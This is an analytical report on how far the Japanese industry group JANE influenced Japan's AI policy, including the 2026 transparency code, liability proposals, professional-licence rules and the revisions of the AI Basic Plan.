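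The government adopted the code on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). It is not binding, and companies can accept all or part of it. The minutes of a panel meeting a week earlier, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), show that officials had narrowed the range of companies covered since the draft and added that the code would not force anyone to reveal trade secrets or security information. JANE had asked for much the same changes, but so had other industry bodies, and a group of eleven AI companies had shared JANE's complaint that the code did not match international frameworks.

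JANE did not get everything it asked for. An official told the panel that cost alone would hardly count as an explanation, even for a small company. The government also deleted an exception that would have let companies cite an open-source model's licence instead of disclosing how its developers trained it. JANE had called this exception extremely important, and it could have helped companies such as Rakuten that build on other developers' open models. One panel member still doubted that a company already in a dispute would answer voluntarily.

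### Professional licences and a dementia-care system

The March 2026 filing mainly listed obstacles to members' AI projects, without naming the companies. Several involved laws that reserve certain work for licensed professionals. One member wanted to offer software to draft a company's articles of incorporation, prepare tax returns and handle social insurance paperwork, but feared breaking the laws on lawyers, tax accountants and labour consultants. Others wanted AI to review contracts or recommend insurance and investments.

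They had some reason to worry, because in August 2025 the Ministry of Justice said that even a service summarising question-and-answer articles on labour matters might count as unauthorised legal practice. JANE's June 2026 comments mention a government guide from that April with a similar warning about AI that gives legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement.

JANE mainly argued that the law was unfair to companies that openly build specialised products, because it mostly restrains them while anyone can ask ChatGPT or Gemini for legal or financial advice. In January 2025 it had raised the options of applying the professional rules to general chatbots too or creating separate rules for AI. By March 2026 it wanted the government to declare specialised services lawful if they warned users about errors and left the final decision to them. It eventually wanted a statute saying that supplying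 legal software is not unauthorised practice.

The unequal treatment is real, but stricter rules for chatbots would also remove it. JANE traced the ban on unlicensed legal work to a 1933 law against people who stirred up other people's disputes, which contract software doesn't do. But licensing also protects clients who can't judge the advice they receive, and a warning label does little to help them tell which answers are wrong. Seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council wrote in June 2026 that modernising the rules for AI should include new or stronger ones where the risk requires it. JANE had made a similar point in December 2025, when it wrote that a review of old laws should also stop AI agents, especially foreign ones, from operating without effective rules.

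The same filing also describes a dementia-care system that a JANE member developed as part of a state-commissioned medical research project. The system uses vital signs, data on the person's surroundings and past care records to predict the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, then suggests care that might prevent them. JANE gave the accuracy as about 80% but did not say how the company had measured it, so it is unclear how many false alarms staff would have to deal with.

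The obstacle to using AI in care homes was the software they already use for billing and records. Much of it has no interface for outside programs and exports little data, so staff have to enter the same information twice and using AI adds to their work. JANE acknowledged that no explicit legal rule was in the way. It proposed more regulation, which would let care homes and residents move their data to outside AI systems and bar vendors from refusing without good reason to connect to tools that the government had found useful.

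### Less liability for companies that follow guidelines

In June 2026 JANE asked for self-regulation based on guidelines, with a legal reward for companies that follow them. Its English summary, *Submitted Comments on the “AI Basic Plan (Draft)”* (2026), calls this liability mitigation. The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. The government publishes guidelines on the responsible development and use of AI.
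2. A company follows them and can show that it did.
3. Its AI system causes harm anyway.
4. The company pays less in damages, or nothing, and regulators likewise reduce or waive any sanction.

JANE reasoned that AI will always make some mistakes and that companies have no incentive to follow soft law unless they get something in return. It was particularly worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because companies could not tell who would be responsible when an agent went wrong. The government's April guide covered civil liability, but JANE thought it had too few examples to help a company plan a service.

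Japanese law already gives careful companies some protection. As Clifford Chance explained, a company is liable only if it acted wilfully or negligently, and then only for ordinary or foreseeable damage. Courts do not award punitive damages. Suppose a lender's chatbot wrongly tells a customer she can postpone a payment, and she incurs ¥300,000 in charges. If the lender had reviewed the chatbot regularly and made it show its sources, a court might well find that the lender had not been negligent.

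JANE's proposal would therefore matter most where a company had followed the guidelines but was still negligent. For instance, the lender might know from complaints that its chatbot kept making this mistake, while the guidelines did not cover complaints. With a full exemption, the lender would owe nothing and the customer would bear the whole ¥300,000. JANE did not say who should compensate her.

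It is also unclear what following the guidelines would mean. The government's draft guideline of December 2025 set no absolute standard and let companies choose measures that suited their situation. JANE supported this approach. It is sensible for advice, but a court would struggle to decide whether a company had complied with guidelines that let it set its own standard. More exact guidelines would be easier to apply, but they would go out of date sooner and give companies a reason to do only what was written. JANE wanted industry to have a larger say in such rules, so the companies that benefited from the protection would help decide how demanding its conditions were. A customer who doubted a company's compliance would need evidence, yet in the same June comments JANE opposed excessive disclosure of system designs and training processes.

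JANE has a point about incentives. A company that pays for careful testing may lose business to one that doesn't, and voluntary guidelines alone don't prevent that. Under a more modest scheme, courts would presume that a company that followed the guidelines had taken reasonable care, unless the customer could show that the company knew of the danger. The lender in the example would still have to pay. JANE's request for liability to be "reduced or waived" could mean either this scheme or a complete exemption, and its July 2026 declaration does not make clear which JANE wants.

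## How far the proposals shaped party and cabinet strategy

JANE's July 2023 paper came too late to influence Japan's first policy proposals on generative AI. Taira's project team had drafted the LDP AI White Paper by 30 March and published it in April. The Liberal Democratic Party's notice *AI web3 White Paper* (2023) reports that his AI and Web3 teams gave Kishida their two white papers together on 9 May. The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May and issued its provisional list of issues on 26 May. JANE submitted its paper, which also paired AI with Web3, on 10 July.

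There is little sign that JANE influenced these documents earlier. Its December 2022 proposal mentioned AI only once. The proposal called for Japan to take an active role in international rule-making, but Japan had already been leading international work on the free flow of data, as the council pointed out in its provisional list. There is no known record of JANE giving evidence to Taira's team.

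The council's eight members were four academics, a lawyer and three company executives. The minutes of its first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list none of them as representing JANE. The clearest documented contact came on 3 July, when Taira and Nishimura spoke at JANE's event. By then both men had set out their AI policies.

Even JANE's striking verb *tsukaitaosu* (to use something to its limit) was already in circulation. The 30 March draft by Taira's team quoted an expert who used it to describe an age in which people would use machines to the full. The verb's appearance in later policy documents therefore does not prove that JANE influenced them.

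### The three texts compared

The Liberal Democratic Party's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), covers most of the subjects JANE raised in July and several others.

| Subject | LDP, April 2023 | AI Strategy Council, May 2023 | JANE, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | A new strategy and a central body to direct AI policy | Stronger central direction, through the council and a team of officials | "Special treatment" for AI and digital transformation |
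| Computing power | More shared computing capacity and support for chip design | Urgent state support, with attention to electricity supply | No request |
| Government use | Immediate pilot projects and a team to help ministries | Ministries to try AI first and set an example | No request specific to AI |
| Private use | Help for small firms to move to the cloud; executives responsible for AI | Shared data systems, training and support for startups | Money and regulatory reform, without details |
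| Regulation | Possible laws for serious risks; a Japanese role in international rules | Existing law first, no excessive rules, Japanese leadership abroad | Rules that assume full use, promoted abroad |

The LDP team was more specific on every subject in the table. It suggested that the government could use AI to help draft answers to questions in parliament, write minutes and check application forms for missing information. On computing power, it named an existing national facility as a model and cited American plans to spend $2.6 billion on AI and British plans to spend £900 million. JANE was more specific mainly on tax and immigration, which it wanted to change for reasons that went well beyond AI.

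The party was also more open to regulation than JANE. Taira's team wanted the government to consider where Japan might need new laws, and identified three areas: serious violations of human rights, national security, and interference with democracy. JANE named no risk that might justify a law. It did ask for Japan to have a role in international rules, but Kishida had already told the council on 11 May that Japan, as chair of the G7, needed to show leadership in making them.

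Some of JANE's later, more detailed requests also followed earlier proposals by others. In December 2025, Mikitani asked the government to let Japanese companies train AI on government data. The LDP team had recommended preparing public data for AI training in April 2023, and a month later the council proposed giving companies and universities access to it.

### From the economic package to the AI Promotion Act

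JANE could have influenced policy made after July 2023, but a resemblance between that policy and its proposals doesn't alone show that it did. Better evidence would be an official text that changed after JANE asked for the change, on a point few others had raised.

The economic package that the Kishida cabinet adopted in November 2023 does not meet this test. It included support for AI computing power, which JANE had not mentioned in July. But Nishimura had told the council in writing in May that his ministry would expand the national computing facility and help companies obtain capacity. He planned to pay for this from the previous year's supplementary budget and was already considering more.

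In an April 2024 white paper, the LDP set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The government later adopted a very similar goal, to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for AI, put it in the title of his slides on science policy in July 2025. JANE's October 2024 slogan, "AI powerhouse", does not appear in the government's 2026 plan. The choice of wording is slight evidence that the government took its goal from the party rather than from JANE.

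JANE more plausibly influenced the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The Act provides for state investigations but has no penalties, and both features match JANE's position. The timing also fits. JANE sent its comments in January 2025, and the government's study group completed its interim report in February. Kiuchi said the bill followed that report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

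JANE was commenting on a draft of the report, so where its comments agree with the Act, it may have been agreeing with the draft. Other parts of the Act have older sources. Taira's team recommended a national AI plan and stronger central direction in April 2023, and the Act provides for both.

### The making of the AI Basic Plan

JANE asked the government to make finance a priority sector a month before the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In the 2026 version, the passage on sharing data still names medicine, education, farming and construction but not finance. Finance appears in a separate list of sectors where the government wants to promote AI.

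Four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets and regulatory reforms. Officials began work on this second plan immediately after the cabinet's decision. Working groups discussed the targets and reforms in February and March 2026, according to a Cabinet Office paper from April.

The Liberal Democratic Party then published another white paper, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), on 19 May. In it, the party's AI subcommittee called for a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". The paper also promoted "responsible" agile governance, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). Both "AI sovereignty" and "responsible agile governance" appear in the government's draft plan, released a month later. Mikitani had asked for "sovereign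 AI" in December 2025, but the party's wording is more recent and closer to the plan's.

Events abroad also influenced the government. It revised the plan after only six months because AI was advancing so quickly, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The draft emphasised cyberattacks because of concern about advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

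On 23 June, JANE submitted 25 comments on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan. Officials then revised the draft and put the new text to the government's AI headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet. The cabinet approved the plan on 14 July, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported. Comparing the draft with the text put to the headquarters is the most direct way to test JANE's influence.

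| JANE's request | Text after the consultation |
|---|---|
| Procurement rules suited to cloud software and startups | Same sentence on "proper" procurement as in the draft |
| Less liability for companies that follow guidelines | No such relief; same promise to keep studying responsibility for harm |
| A definition of AI sovereignty that covers where AI runs and who controls it | Models added to the areas where Japan needs autonomy, but none of JANE's conditions |
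| Attention to confidential computing | No mention |
| Deductions greater than the cost of AI software | Same general reference to tax measures |
| Continual review of legal interpretations that hold back AI services | Stronger commitment to review laws and guidelines |
| "Autonomous AI" in place of "Agentic AI" as the English term | "Agentic AI" kept; Japanese term changed |

JANE's most likely success is the commitment to review laws and guidelines. Officials strengthened the same sentence to which JANE had attached its complaint about professional licences. In the draft, a single council on digital and administrative reform was to lead the review. In the new text, the government would reorganise that council, have it work with the AI headquarters and the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, and set up a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate the ministries.

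Most of the change, though, concerns who will carry out the review. The passage does not mention lawyers or tax accountants, and JANE had not asked for a new team. Regulatory reform officials told the government's expert panel on 26 June that they were already examining how the law on lawyers applied to AI legal services. JANE's comment may have helped, but the government had other reasons to make this change.

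JANE objected that "Agentic AI" had no clear agreed definition and preferred "Autonomous AI". Another respondent objected to the Japanese term because it suggested that AI would make decisions entirely by itself. Officials accepted the second objection and changed the Japanese term to one closer to "agentic", roughly the opposite of what JANE wanted.

### What officials told JANE

The government received 8,774 comments, 153 of them from organisations, and published replies to 24 that it considered representative. Four of the 24 match passages in JANE's submission almost word for word, although the published replies do not name the respondents. The four comments concern the length of the consultation, AI sovereignty, human oversight of AI and civil liability.

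Officials evidently read JANE's submission and thought several of its points worth answering, but their answers committed them to little. They noted the comment on sovereignty for future reference and said they would consider JANE's views on human oversight in later discussions. Their reply on liability was the most encouraging. They said they would collect and analyse more cases, as JANE had asked, so that companies could use the results to plan services. If they do, JANE can reasonably claim to have contributed. But they did not promise the reduced liability JANE wanted for companies that follow guidelines.

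The revised draft added an item on the unauthorised use of people's voices, including possible changes to the law on unfair competition. One of the published comments had asked for protection for voice actors, though officials may have planned the addition anyway. JANE's requests on procurement and liability led to no comparable addition.

### Others wanted the same things

Keidanren shared much of JANE's position. In October 2023, it said the debate about whether to use AI was over and called for a comprehensive strategy, wider use of AI, stronger development in Japan, and rules compatible with those of other countries. If JANE deserves credit for the government's enthusiasm for AI, Keidanren probably deserves at least as much. But Keidanren's paper, like JANE's, came after the LDP AI White Paper, so neither can have started the policy.

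The preference for soft law predated JANE's proposals. When the council met in 2023, two ministries already had guidelines for companies that developed or used AI, and Japan had no binding law specifically on AI. One council member wanted to rely on soft law as far as possible. Another thought the choice between hard and soft law was too simple, since a well-designed law could make business more predictable. JANE's later request for mostly soft law was well within this range of opinion.

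JANE has a stronger claim to have influenced industrial strategy. In October 2024 it proposed small models for fields such as robotics. The 2026 plan, which the government published in draft some twenty months later, gives priority to "vertical AI", which is specialised for a particular field, and "physical AI", which operates machines such as robots. These priorities closely resemble JANE's proposal.

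Members of the AI Strategy Council discussed compact models and high-quality data at their first meeting, in May 2023. In its provisional list, the council suggested combining AI with Japanese strengths such as manufacturing. Japan also had an obvious reason to specialise, because it could not match American and Chinese spending on general-purpose models. JANE and the government could easily have reached the same strategy separately, although JANE may have helped make it more popular.

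Some of JANE's smaller requests also reflected concerns that officials would have heard even if it had sent nothing. Two other published comments asked for clearer thinking about how closely people should supervise AI agents. At the panel meeting on 26 June, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC and the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka both raised the problem of unclear responsibility when such agents cause harm.

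### Access, and five days to comment

JANE had better access to politicians than most organisations of its size. It handed its 2023 paper to the prime minister in person, invited ministers and legislators to its events, and answered government consultations. Its most regular channel was probably Mikitani's seat on the Digital Agency's advisory council, where he could submit opinions directly.

On 22 May 2026 Mikitani used his council seat to argue for Japanese AI built on open-source models. Four weeks later, the draft AI plan included open-source models in the "trustworthy" AI that Japan should develop. He may have influenced the draft, but no known document connects it to his argument. His council dealt with digital policy in general, while the AI plan had its own expert panel. The twelve panel members who attended on 26 June included executives of the AI companies Sakana AI and ABEJA,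 but the minutes list none of the twelve as representing JANE.

JANE's events were sometimes badly timed to influence policy. It held JX Live! 2026 on 28 July, two weeks after the cabinet approved the second plan, so the resulting declaration could at best affect the next revision. That revision should come fairly soon, since the government intends to revise the plan every year for now.

The consultation came very late, and the Cabinet Office accepted comments for only three working days, from Friday 19 June to Tuesday 23 June. JANE complained that this was too short to hear from industry and asked for about a month. The complaint seems justified, because JANE normally surveys its members before it responds to officials, and a company could hardly consult its lawyers and engineers in that time. JANE had made a similar complaint about the government's earlier guideline on responsible AI development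 and use.

Officials asked for understanding and blamed the schedule. The expert panel discussed a revised version on 26 June, just three days after the deadline, which left little time to reconsider the plan in light of nearly 9,000 comments. Fukuoka suspected that many of the comments had come from AI bots.

The officials also promised to create more ways to hear from industry, including individual meetings. A month-long consultation would help small organisations and private citizens as well as JANE, while individual meetings would mostly help groups that already have staff and contacts. The meetings could also make it harder for outsiders to find out who had changed the plan.
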